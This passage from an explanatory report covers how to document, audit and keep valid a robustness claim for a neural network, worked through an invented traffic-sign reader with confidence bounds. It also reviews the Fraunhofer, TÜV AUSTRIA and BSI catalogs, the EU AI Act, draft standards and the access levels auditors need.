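The Fraunhofer catalog by Poretschkin and colleagues requires most of these items. For each disturbance within the application boundary, the provider must choose and justify a measure and a target range. The provider must also state how well the test data cover the conditions up to the boundary.

The catalog's simplest measure of coverage is the share of cells in a grid that contain at least one picture. For partly covered signs, the rows could be branches, dirt and snow, and the columns could be signs covered up to a quarter and signs covered between a quarter and a half. If there are no pictures of snow, two of the six cells are empty, so coverage is 67%. The measure is crude because a single picture fills a cell, but it makes a missing condition hard to overlook.

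The provider then documents the training and test data, the steps it took in training to make the network more robust, and the tests of the network on its own and installed in the car. It must also show that it looked for rare or difficult inputs, such as a ball that rolls onto the road from behind a parked car. It records any weakness it finds and the remedy. In one of the catalog's examples, developers found that a network recognised ships mainly by the waves around them, so they retrained it on pictures with more varied waves.

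In the catalog's overall assessment, the provider has to show that the network meets the criteria and document every deviation, explicitly including requirements met only in part or "not always". Documenting these may be the catalog's most useful duty, because a partly met requirement is easy to record as fully met.

Suppose the provider tests 2,000 partly covered signs and the network misreads four of them, all in the more heavily covered half:

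| Share of the sign covered | Signs | Misread | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Supports the 0.5% target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% | Yes |
| 25–50% | 1,000 | 4 | 0.91% | No |
| Both together | 2,000 | 4 | 0.46% | Yes |

The provider can claim to have met the target for partly covered signs as a whole, provided that both levels of coverage are about equally common on the road. The test included too few heavily covered signs to show whether the network meets the target for them. Their observed error rate of 0.4% is below the 0.5% target, but if it stayed at 0.4%, the provider would need to test roughly 14,000 such signs to show that the network meets the target.

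The provider should choose the levels before the test, because if it chose them afterwards it could merge groups until the failing one disappears. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 allows providers to divide the results into regions but requires them to justify the division so that it doesn't skew the evaluation.

### A one-page record for the sign reader

All the entries in this record are invented.

| Item | Entry |
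|---|---|
| System | Network version 4.2 with the standard camera |
| Application domain | Fixed speed-limit signs on German country roads, in daylight |
| Claim | The network misreads at most 0.5% of signs that branches or dirt cover by up to half (95% confidence) |
| Tested | Branches and dirt, at two levels: up to 25% and 25–50% of the sign |
| Not tested | Snow, because none fell during the test period; deliberate stickers, because the attack test has not started |
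| Test data | 2,000 images of 2,000 different signs on randomly chosen roads across Germany, May to September 2026; none of these signs is in the training data |
| Method | One image per sign from a moving car; any wrong limit counts as an error; test plan of 14 April 2026 fixes the target, levels and number of signs; one attempt |
| Overall result | 4 of 2,000 misread (0.2%); upper bound 0.46%; target met |
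| Result by level | Up to 25% covered: 0 of 1,000, target met. 25–50% covered: 4 of 1,000, upper bound 0.91%, target not shown |
| The four errors | 30 read as 80; 50 read as 60; 70 read as 50; 100 read as 120 |
| Residual risk | Unknown for snow and stickers; also unknown how many misreadings of covered signs the map check catches |
| Instructions for drivers | "The display may be wrong if something covers a sign. Do not rely on it in snow. The sign on the road always applies." |

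A marketing department could summarise the same test this way: "Our sign reader is extremely robust and reads 99.8% of signs correctly, even when they are hard to see." The figure is accurate for the 2,000 signs tested. But a buyer in Norway would think that "hard to see" includes snow, and no reader could tell that the result comes from summer daylight in Germany. The summary also presents the observed rate as certain, although the test supports only a rate of about 99.5%.

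The list of individual errors takes up one line, but it lets an evaluator check the failure analysis. That analysis assumed that one in ten uncaught errors gives a limit at least 30 km/h too high. One of the four errors is of this kind, which is compatible with the assumption. If there had been two, the evaluator should have become suspicious, because with a true share of one in ten, at least two out of four would occur only about 5% of the time. (This treats the errors that get past the map check as similar to the rest, which the provider would also have to justify.)

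The entry for residual risk is more than a formality, because the provider derived the 0.5% target for *all* partly covered signs, including snow-covered ones. The fleet passes 20 million partly covered signs a year, so the target allows 100,000 misreadings before the map check. Suppose that snow covers a tenth of these signs. At the upper bound of 0.46%, the network would misread 82,800 of the other 18 million. That leaves 17,200 misreadings for two million snow-covered signs, or

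$$\frac{17{,}200}{2{,}000{,}000} = 0.86\%$$

The failure analysis therefore holds only if the network misreads no more than about 0.9% of snow-covered signs, and nobody has measured that rate. The carmaker can either wait for the winter tests or switch the sign reader off when the car detects snow.

The provider can tailor the document to its readers. The authority and the evaluator need the whole document, while a driver needs only the last row. Once the provider has tested stickers, it should tell its customers that some designs fool the network, but publishing the designs would be unwise.

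### BSI's criteria for cloud services

A carmaker may also rent AI services over the internet, for example to label its training pictures. It then has no access to the network or its test data, so it depends even more on the provider's record. For such services, BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) sets a baseline of security that independent auditors can assess.

The catalogue requires the provider to systematically analyse the effects of a lack of robustness and to take measures to improve robustness. In the audit report, the provider should tell customers what form of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it, and what its limits are. For the sign reader, the form would be robustness to branches and dirt, the extent would be the upper bound of 0.46%, and the limits would include snow and stickers.

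These criteria make robustness visible but don't set a minimum level. BSI says it is an open question how far auditors can audit robustness, especially for connectionist systems. It is reasonable to let customers judge whether the documented level is sufficient, because the same labelling service might be good enough for sorting holiday photographs but too unreliable for traffic signs. However, customers then also bear the remaining risk.

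Such a report is not an official approval. AIC4 is voluntary, no procedure exists to certify that a provider meets its criteria, and BSI neither selects the auditors nor reviews their reports. BSI recommends that customers request reports at the start and then regularly, for example every year, and analyse them in detail. Customers usually also need a report under C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud services, because AIC4 covers only the risks specific to AI. BSI has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria is in progress.

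### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Three of its articles and one annex matter most for robustness:

| Provision | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Prepare technical documentation for authorities, including the system version, the test procedures and data, the measures of robustness, signed and dated test reports, and the system's limitations and foreseeable risks |
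| Article 13 | Give the organisations that use the system instructions with the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect, and known circumstances that may affect them |
| Article 15 | Achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life |

Article 15 of the AI Act also requires the instructions to declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics used. It doesn't repeat this duty for robustness, so a provider who reads only Article 15 could conclude that an accuracy figure is enough. Article 13, however, requires the instructions to state the level of robustness as well. None of these provisions requires a confidence level or a list of disturbances that the provider chose not to test. A provider could therefore probably fill in every heading of Annex IV and still omit these two facts, which distinguish the sign reader's record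 from the advertisement.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July amendment to the AI Act, postponed these duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are products under the safety laws in Annex I, or safety components of such products. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Buyers may therefore encounter systems without this documentation for years, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

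The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, provide the information listed in Annex IV on a simplified form, which the European Commission has to design. A short form can work, as the sign reader's record shows, but it should have space for exclusions and for results by level.

The sign reader itself is mostly outside these rules, because EU vehicle law is in Section B of Annex I, and Articles 11, 13 and 15 don't apply directly to products in that section. According to the European Union, the laws for these products will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". The articles can apply directly to a network that detects tumours, because the law on medical devices is in Section A. The sign reader's provider would still be wise to use Annex IV as a checklist, since similar duties are likely to apply to cars eventually.

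### The standards are late

Standards are supposed to turn the AI Act's general wording into testable requirements. If a provider follows a *harmonised standard*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. No harmonised standard for robustness exists yet.

The main candidate was prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness ("prEN" marks a European standard still in preparation). In December 2025, AESIA described it as the future foundation for assessing both properties. The comment period ended on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a notice from Serbia's standards institute. By July, however, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency instead.

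DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards institute's project list, shows that work on a separate part for robustness, Part 5, began on 4 August 2026, the same day as Part 4, on accuracy. That was less than 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. An evaluator who finds "tested according to prEN 18229-2" in a robustness record should ask which text the provider used, because it may be a draft that the standards bodies have since replaced.

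A separate draft standard on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, covers deliberate attacks. According to its iTeh Standards catalogue entry, it will provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure against adversarial examples or manipulated training data is adequate. A provider that claims both natural and adversarial robustness will therefore probably have to consult two standards.

The international draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers statistical tests of neural networks, is further along. The December 2025 text was circulated for comment, so the final version may differ. It requires the organisation to justify its thresholds. If the organisation sets none at the outset, it must set them during the design stage, based on the system's performance in a first evaluation. This rule is practical but risky, because the first result can easily become the target. A provider whose first network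 misreads 2% of covered signs might accept that rate, although the failure analysis allows only 0.5%.

### Who should set the threshold

Tamponi and colleagues criticise Article 15 for setting general goals without parameters, measures or acceptable limits. They expect the planned standards to be too general as well, which would let providers interpret them as they like and could lead to superficial compliance. The new projects have not removed this concern. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which summarises the part on accuracy, describes that part as "not specific to any particular sector".

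Putting a number in the law itself would make little sense. The sign reader's 0.5% follows from the size of the fleet, the map check and how attentive drivers are, and a network that screens job applications has no equivalent of these.

Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of guidance. A general standard would define the terms and principles, and sector standards would list the relevant disturbances and link them to suitable tests. A public collection of recommended methods, to which providers could propose additions, would supplement the standards. This would help because a benchmark can become obsolete within months, while a standard takes years to develop.

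By contrast, Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission's own experts, at its Joint Research Centre, want a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. The Centre also wants the general requirements to be clear enough for specific uses, a combination they consider hardly feasible. The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies leaves more room for Tamponi and colleagues' approach. It allows sector-specific specifications and calls for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to choose between them.

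The case for sector standards is strong, but writing them takes time and experts, and the general standards have already missed their original deadline of April 2025. If providers help to write a collection of tests, it could also fill up with tests that their own products pass, so someone independent would have to review the proposals.

Some rules could apply to every sector before this work is finished. A general standard could require an upper bound with a stated confidence level, results for each disturbance and level, and a list of what the provider didn't test. Tamponi and colleagues call for such "minimal evidence requirements" in the general standards. These requirements alone would not make the sign reader safer, but they would rule out the advertisement's 99.8% as evidence of compliance. Road safety authorities could then decide how many misread signs are acceptable.

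### What providers report in practice

Even a good list of duties is of little use if developers find it too laborious to follow. In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) describe the Fraunhofer catalog as the most comprehensive guideline they know, but also as cumbersome. It groups duties by risk, so a developer who wants to check everything about data has to go through six chapters.

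Brajovic and colleagues propose four short documents that follow the order of development, one each for the intended use, the data, the model and its operation. The documents build on *model cards*, a standard format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 for describing trained networks. Brajovic's team interviewed certification experts and developers and tried out the documents on three applications.

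Short documents are more likely to get written, but splitting the record can separate a result from its exclusions. The exclusion of snow might be in the document on intended use, and the 0.46% in the one on the model. Someone who reads only the document on the model would again think that the result covers snow. The provider should therefore repeat the exclusions wherever it gives the result.

Existing model cards are often weakest on these points. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained networks. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty. Many of these networks are experiments or hobby projects, so the result is weak evidence about carmakers. But it suggests that developers who can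 choose what to document are more likely to describe how they built a network than where it fails.

Large companies don't necessarily do better. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly study by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores the developers of leading AI models on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when individual scores ranged from 14 to 95. The 2025 edition changed some questions and added new companies, so the fall doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. The index also covers many subjects besides robustness, such as training data and computing power. But technical obstacles don't easily explain such a wide range of scores, and a customer who receives a thin record has good reason to ask for more.

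## Judging a robustness claim without a formal guarantee

The sign reader's record could still be wrong even though it has an entry under every heading. Its claim about partly covered signs is based on a road test instead of a proof, and so far the evaluator has only the provider's account of that test.

The burden of proof should be settled before anyone looks at the evidence. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare its starting assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden on whoever wants to overturn it. For a robustness claim, the evaluator should presume that the network misses its target until the evidence shows otherwise, as Schweighofer and colleagues do in the audits of TÜV AUSTRIA. With the opposite presumption, a provider could pass by testing only ten signs, because a network that misreads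 1% of signs, twice the allowed rate, gets all ten right 90% of the time.

### From the claim to a verdict

An evaluator can work through the following steps:

| Step | Question about the sign reader |
|---|---|
| Check that the claim is complete | Does it name the version, behaviour, disturbances, application domain, target and confidence level? |
| Trace each result to the claim | Did the laboratory test version 4.2 with the standard camera? |
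| Check the test data | Are the signs independent of each other and of the training data, and do they represent German country roads? |
| Repeat some of the tests | Does the network give the same answers on the same images? |
| Add tests that the provider didn't choose | Does the network also cope with roads and kinds of dirt that the evaluator picked? |
| Look for evidence against the claim | Are there complaints, discarded tests or earlier failures? |
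| Reach a verdict | Does the evidence support the claim, a narrower one or neither? |

If the claim has no target, the evaluator should send it back rather than suggest one, because the target would then be chosen after the results were known.

The evaluator traces the reported figure back to its source. The upper bound of 0.46% is calculated from four errors in 2,000 readings, the readings come from image files, and a log should record which network version processed those files. If any of these links is missing, the figure may still be right, but the evaluator can't use it to support this claim.

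Running the network again on all 2,000 stored images takes minutes, so the evaluator may as well repeat that part completely. Sampling makes more sense for slow work, such as test drives. The labels are also worth checking in full, which one person can do by eye in less than six hours at ten seconds per image. If the evaluator checked only 100 random images and found no wrong label, up to 3% of all labels, or 60 images, could still be wrong, and four errors are enough to decide this test. The danger is greatest if an earlier version of the network produced the labels, because both versions may misread the same sign and the test would then count the error as a success.

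The evaluator's own tests matter because a provider can prepare for tests it knows. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that developers can change a model's answers on the test cases without correcting the underlying flaw. This can happen without dishonesty, since a provider that improved the network on signs obscured by branches and dirt may never have considered a sign behind a wire fence. The provider should freeze the version before it learns what the evaluator will test. The evaluator should write a test plan in advance and report every result, since evaluators can also select only favourable or unfavourable ones.

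To find evidence against the claim, an evaluator has to ask for things that a provider has no reason to volunteer, such as abandoned test runs and complaints from test drivers. If the claim covers attacks, the evaluator should look for signs that the search for attacks was weak. Auditors at TÜV AUSTRIA found that some developers concentrated on cases that met their expectations and overlooked cases where the model did badly.

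The evaluator can accept the claim, narrow it or reject it. The report should distinguish a claim shown to be false from one with too little evidence. If the network misread 30 of 2,000 different signs, the true error rate would be at least about 1.1% with 95% confidence, and the evaluator could reject the 0.5% claim as wrong. If it misread none of 200, the claim might well be true, but the provider would have shown only that the rate is at most about 1.5%, with the same confidence.

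### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. Grey-box access gives the evaluator only some internal values. Each kind of access allows different steps of the audit.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What this allows for the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to inputs of their choice | Tests with new pictures; attacks that need no gradient or that come from another network |
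| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the score for each speed limit | Finding signs on which the right answer barely won; attacks guided by the scores |
| White-box | Weights, intermediate calculations and gradients | Attacks that use the gradient; examining what the network has learned; retraining it to uncover hidden behaviour |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, data and internal test results | Checking whether test signs were in the training data; finding tests that the provider left out |

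An evaluator who has to choose between outside-the-box access and access to the weights gives up something either way. With only outside-the-box access, they can't run any tests on the network, and they can't learn from the weights where the test pictures came from.

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. In a black-box audit, the provider can't dispute that its system gave the answers and doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, and the same test works on different systems and after retraining. They acknowledge that such an audit can't establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But they think auditors often don't need full access to the training process, because an audit method for many systems can't depend on the details of each one.

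Casper and colleagues think that a rigorous audit needs more than a system's answers. Evaluators who see only the answers have to guess which inputs are relevant, and they easily miss failures on inputs that ordinary test sets don't contain. For example, an evaluator would have to think of putting a yellow note on a stop sign to discover that a network then classifies it as a 100 km/h sign.

Casper and colleagues have the better argument about deliberate attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests, one network kept a robust accuracy of 35.8% against a search that didn't use the gradient, but searches that did use it reduced that accuracy to zero. The weights are less useful than the data and documents for checking robustness to rain, dirt and branches, because the most likely faults are in how the provider collected and counted its pictures.

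Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason for refusing to give an evaluator gradients. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any calculation on the network but can't copy its weights. The evaluator could work through a restricted interface or on a computer at the provider's premises, under a contract that forbids leaks. When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors of the leading AI systems had mostly received black-box access, as far as the public knew.

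Auditors should always state in the verdict what access they had. Owotogbe and colleagues require an access policy that specifies what the auditor can and can't inspect, for how long, and how the restrictions limit the conclusions. If the sign reader's evaluator never had access to gradients, a favourable verdict shouldn't extend to attackers who know the weights.

### Faults that auditors have found

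TÜV AUSTRIA has been developing its audit catalog with the Johannes Kepler University in Linz since 2019. The catalog covers software security, ethics and data privacy, and above all functional requirements, whose 13 sections follow a system from the definition of its task to its operation and documentation. For each section, Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from the company's own audits. Several of them could easily happen to the sign reader's provider:

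| Fault that the auditors found | What it would mean for the sign reader |
|---|---|
| Developers simulated operating conditions with image filters | The network has met grey haze but never fog |
| Images from one video were in both the training and the test data | The network has already seen the test signs |
| All the data came from German-speaking countries, but the system was for all of Europe | Nobody knows how it reads Norwegian signs |
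| The test set was too small for a confident conclusion | A perfect result on 200 signs has to support a 0.5% target |
| Developers ignored systematic errors in difficult cases because the overall result looked good enough | The average hides the heavily covered signs |
| Nobody tested the input checks on their own | The fog detector may not work |

The list is valuable because it comes from real audits, but it doesn't show how common each fault is, and TÜV AUSTRIA earns money by finding such faults. An evaluator can find most of them without access to the weights, by asking for the data and reading how the developers handled it.

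Even careful researchers make such mistakes. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known 2017 study in which Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They first split the images at random, so X-rays of the same patient ended up in both the training and test sets, and the network could recognise patients instead of the disease. When they accounted for this overlap in a later version, the network performed worse.

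Independent data can still be unrepresentative. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a network that detects scratches on metal parts, 80% of which are blue and the rest red. On a random sample, the network can reach 80% accuracy by classifying every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. On a sample with equal numbers of both colours, 80% accuracy would mean that it classifies at least 60% of the red parts correctly. Either sample is valid, but readers need to know which one the tester used to interpret the figure. TÜV AUSTRIA therefore requires the provider to describe how to draw the sample in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The sign reader's test used equal numbers of lightly and heavily covered signs. If four out of five covered signs on real roads were heavily covered, the observed error rate would be 0.32% instead of 0.2%.

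Schweighofer and colleagues state that a certificate from this catalog isn't part of an accredited scheme and doesn't replace the assessment that the AI Act requires.

BSI has tried an audit on a system much like the sign reader. In *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023), a BSI official presents the results of a project that drew up 50 general requirements for AI in vehicles and applied some of them to a traffic sign classifier. The classifier had an accuracy of more than 99% on the well-known German collection. One requirement was that its performance stay within the permitted worst-case error. The project turned this requirement into two tests with a threshold of 90%, and the classifier failed both. It got 2,031 of 2,580 pictures right (78.72%) in heavy rain and 552 (21.40%) under a PGD attack.

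It passed the check for independent training and test data because the source code split the pictures into three sets with none in common and the sets appeared independent. That test is too lenient for this collection, because the 30 pictures of each sign can end up in different sets. An evaluator has to confirm that no sign appears in more than one set.

The two failures are more reliable than the pass, because a fault in the data that would invalidate a narrow pass often doesn't overturn a clear failure. Even if the 2,580 pictures showed only 86 different signs, chance would be unlikely to explain a result 11 points below the threshold in heavy rain. If the network had already seen some of the signs in training, that should have raised its scores.

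Heat maps also showed that the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier's decision matched the sign's digits, colour or shape. Schweighofer and colleagues list overconfidence based on such maps as a typical mistake. A network can rely on the right part of a picture and still misclassify it, so a heat map can expose a shortcut but shouldn't count as evidence of robustness.

### 2,000 images of 100 signs

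The sign reader's record describes its test data as 2,000 images of 2,000 different signs. The evaluator asks for the original files, sorts them by location and finds 100 places, with 20 images from each. The camera took each set of 20 as the car approached a sign. The provider's software gave every image its own sign number, which led to an honest mistake in the record.

With 20 images per sign and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the number of images has to be divided by 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 2,000 images are therefore equivalent to about 190 independent ones. Even if the network had made no errors, 190 independent images would only support a claim that the error rate is below about 1.6%, which is more than three times the target.

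The provider reasonably objects that the errors in this test look almost independent. The four misread images showed different limits (30, 50, 70 and 100), so they came from four different signs, and the network read each of those signs correctly in its other 19 images. If the correlation were 0.5, the network should have misread about half of those other images too.

However, 100 signs are too few to show that errors in different images of the same sign are independent on the road. Suppose the network misreads 1% of covered signs in every image, perhaps because a branch hides the same part of a digit throughout the approach. The error rate would then be at least twice the target, and errors on the same sign would be highly correlated. A random sample of 100 covered signs would include none of them 37% of the time, and the provider would then see the same results as here.

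The evaluator can avoid guessing the correlation by randomly choosing one image of each sign. According to the record, there was supposed to be only one image per sign anyway. Suppose the 100 chosen images include none of the four misread ones, an outcome that had an 81% chance.

| How the evaluator counts | Errors | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every image as a separate sign, as in the record | 4 of 2,000 | 0.46% |
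| Correlation of 0.5, ignoring the four errors | 0 of 190 | 1.6% |
| One image per sign, drawn by lot | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| A sign as misread if the network misread any of its 20 images | 4 of 100 | 8.9% |

The 8.9% figure applies to a stricter measure, the share of signs that the network misreads at some point during the approach. For the claim in the record, 3.0% is the fairest figure because it needs no assumption about the correlation. The results by level are weakened even more. With 50 signs at each level, the upper bound is 5.8%, so the provider can no longer say that the network met the target on lightly covered signs.

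The evaluator should therefore narrow the claim: *On German country roads, in daylight from May to September, network version 4.2 with the standard camera misreads at most 3% of fixed speed-limit signs that branches or dirt cover by up to half (95% confidence).*

The true rate may be far lower, but the carmaker can't count on that. If the network misread 3% of all partly covered signs, the failure analysis would give 60,000 uncaught errors a year instead of 10,000, and 12 cars that keep going too fast instead of two.

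The provider needs to test the network on new signs, with one image of each and preferably on roads that the evaluator picks, because more images of the same 100 signs won't settle the matter. If the true error rate is 0.2%, the network has only a 63% chance of passing a test on 2,000 different signs that allows up to four errors. With 3,500 signs and up to ten errors, that chance rises to 90%, and a network that just misses the target has less than a 5% chance of passing. The larger test is worth the extra work, because a failure would lead to a third round and make it harder to decide how many attempts the provider should get.

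### Writing the doubts into the argument

A verdict such as "at most 3%" depends on reasoning that a table of results doesn't show. Safety engineers write this reasoning down in an *assurance case*, a structured argument from evidence to a claim. The main claim is at the top. Below it are smaller claims that together should be enough to establish it, each with its own evidence. When the main claim is that a system is safe, engineers call the document a *safety case*. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and in 2021 researchers at the University of York published a method for building them for machine learning systems.

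For the sign reader, the main claim is the error rate on partly covered signs. It holds if the laboratory tested the version that is in the car, the test signs represent those on the road, the scoring was correct, and the test included enough signs. Writing these conditions out makes it harder to overlook one. In its original argument, the provider did not address whether the 2,000 images showed 2,000 different signs.

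An ordinary assurance case collects reasons to believe the claim. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed also recording reasons to doubt it, which they call *defeaters*. A defeater can be a doubt about the claim, the evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Confidence grows as people resolve these doubts, so another thousand images of the same 100 signs would not increase it.

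| Doubt | What it attacks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The network may misread more than 0.5% of heavily covered signs | The claim | Open until the larger test |
| The images show only 100 signs | The evidence | Confirmed; claim narrowed to 3% |
| An earlier network may have produced the labels | The evidence | Resolved; the evaluator checked all 2,000 images |
| A summer test may not apply to snow | The step from evidence to claim | Accepted; the claim excludes snow |

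The list of doubts can't be turned into a probability, because one open doubt may matter more than three resolved ones. It also contains only the doubts that somebody thought of or wanted to find. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe after some 30 years of flying, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Someone who gains nothing from a favourable result should therefore add doubts to the list before the evaluator accepts the argument.

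### How well developed the audit methods are

Researchers know much less about whether audits of this kind work than about what they should contain. Owotogbe and colleagues have gone furthest in listing the contents. They searched 2,890 publications, derived 43 requirements from the 74 studies they kept, and asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". A 44th requirement, which nobody rated because it came from the practitioners' comments, is that auditors identify parts from other companies and consider what happens if those parts fail or change. For the sign reader, these parts would include the digital map.

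The 81.2% measures opinion. 87.5% of the respondents agreed that an audit should check the quality of its data, which is hard to disagree with. Only about a third of them had taken part in robustness audits or assessments, and about four in five had at most three years' experience in the field. The researchers invited 1,720 people and 143 replied. People who care about audits were probably more likely to reply.

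Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits. They propose giving several auditors the same system, some with the requirements and some without, and comparing what they find. The sign reader's record would suit such an experiment because it contains a known fault. The 44 requirements are a good checklist for avoiding omissions, but there is no evidence yet that auditors who use them find more faults.

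In 2022, Berghoff and colleagues, from organisations including BSI, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the German association of testing companies, tried to rate how auditable AI systems are. Their *Certification Readiness Matrix* has a row for each phase in a system's life and for its surroundings, and columns for security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell gets a score from 0 (no auditability) to 10 (full auditability).

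Traceability and risk management came out best, and performance did well in some respects, because auditors can largely use existing methods for ordinary software. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability still needed the most work. In the matrix, "robustness" means natural robustness and attacks belong under "security", so both natural and adversarial robustness are in the weak group. Berghoff and colleagues thought breakthroughs were unlikely to make these aspects fully auditable soon.

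The matrix's scores come from ten workshop talks and reflect the best result from any of them, so they show what was possible in at least one case rather than what auditors usually achieve. They were also set by intuition, with a warning to readers not to overrate them. The difference between the columns is more credible than any single score, since it fits how hard robustness is to test. It also points to a risk for customers, because the robustness claim may be the weakest part of a long report even if the documents are well kept and the risk management is orderly.

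### The comparison with a driving test

Critics can object that an audit without a proof does more harm than good, because a buyer who sees a favourable verdict stops worrying even though an untested branch or sticker could still make the network fail. The record of broken defences against attacks supports this objection, as does the BSI project's decision to pass data that may not have been independent.

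Berghoff and colleagues (2020) considered what to do if neural networks never get more than probabilistic guarantees, and compared the situation to a driving test. A person who passes may still break the rules or cause an accident, but the test enforces a certain standard, and society accepts the remaining risk. Berghoff and colleagues suggest that an AI system could similarly have to pass a special test for regulatory approval. Users should then be told the risks, the benefits and the conditions under which the assessment is valid.

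Requiring a proof of robustness before every use would hold neural networks to a stricter standard than people apply to each other. It would also rule out networks that make fewer mistakes than the drivers they help.

A driving test is a poor guide to how much testing a network needs. A practical driving test in Germany takes less than an hour. If a learner reads 60 speed-limit signs correctly without a mistake, the statistics alone support only the claim that their error rate is below about 5%. Examiners can accept so little evidence because they already know a lot about people. A learner who can read a sign in the open can almost certainly read it behind a thin branch, as millions of drivers before them could. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a network. The 50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures but differed widely on pixelated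 ones.

The number of cars matters too. A learner who passes by luck adds one bad driver, and other drivers will mostly make different mistakes, whereas a sign reader that passes by luck goes into 100,000 cars, and a branch that makes one car misread a sign will probably make the next one misread it too. The carmaker can spread the cost of a test over the whole fleet, so it can afford to test 3,500 signs when a driving school could not.

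A verdict creates false confidence when it is broader than its evidence. In the sign reader's case, the audit reduced confidence by raising the figure from 0.5% to 3%, and a formal proof about the network would not have revealed that the provider had miscounted its signs. The objection is a good argument against short certificates, but not against audits, because a buyer who sees only "passed" can't tell whether the test used 100 signs or 3,500.

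Berghoff and colleagues also accept that some systems may never pass such a test. They write that if a system can't be guaranteed to reach an acceptable level of risk, a ban could be justified in extreme cases for particularly safety-critical uses. The sign reader doesn't need a ban, because the carmaker can disconnect it from the cruise control and use it only to display the speed limit until the larger test is finished.

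## Keeping a robustness claim valid after deployment

Suppose the sign reader passes the larger test, misreading seven of 3,500 different signs partly covered by branches or dirt. Its error rate is 0.2%, with an upper bound of 0.38%, and the carmaker reconnects it to the cruise control. The result holds for network version 4.2, the standard camera and roads like those in the test. At least one of these will probably change within a year or two.

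### What makes a sound result obsolete

Retraining produces a different network, even if the provider changes only the random seed. *Fine-tuning*, which continues the training of a finished network on new data, can also reduce robustness while the ordinary test score rises. In 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues at Stanford University adapted pretrained image networks to new tasks, either by fine-tuning all the weights or by training only the last layer, and tested them on ten data sets with changed conditions. On average, fine-tuning all the weights gave 2 percentage points more accuracy on ordinary pictures but 7 points less on the changed ones. A carmaker that fine-tunes the sign reader for Norway might therefore make it worse at reading dirty signs in Germany.

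Compression makes a network fit on a cheaper chip by removing weights or storing them less precisely. Sara Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that this can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while making the network worse mainly on unusual or noisy pictures. These include pictures of partly covered signs, so a good score on clear signs is weak evidence that the compressed network can read partly covered ones.

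A result can also become outdated when the network hasn't changed. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) sort the causes in medicine into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. In one example, software for detecting hip fractures relied on particular X-ray scanner models, so a new scanner could make it less accurate. In another, radiologists relied too much on software for reading mammograms and became worse at spotting disease themselves. If drivers get used to the sign reader and miss five in a hundred of its dangerous errors instead of one, ten cars a year will keep going too fast instead of two, even though the network is as good as before.

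A larger fleet can also invalidate the claim. The 0.5% target allows 10,000 uncaught errors a year in a fleet of 100,000 cars. If the provider keeps that allowance and the fleet triples, the target falls to 0.17%. The upper bound of 0.38% meets the target only for fleets of up to about 130,000 cars.

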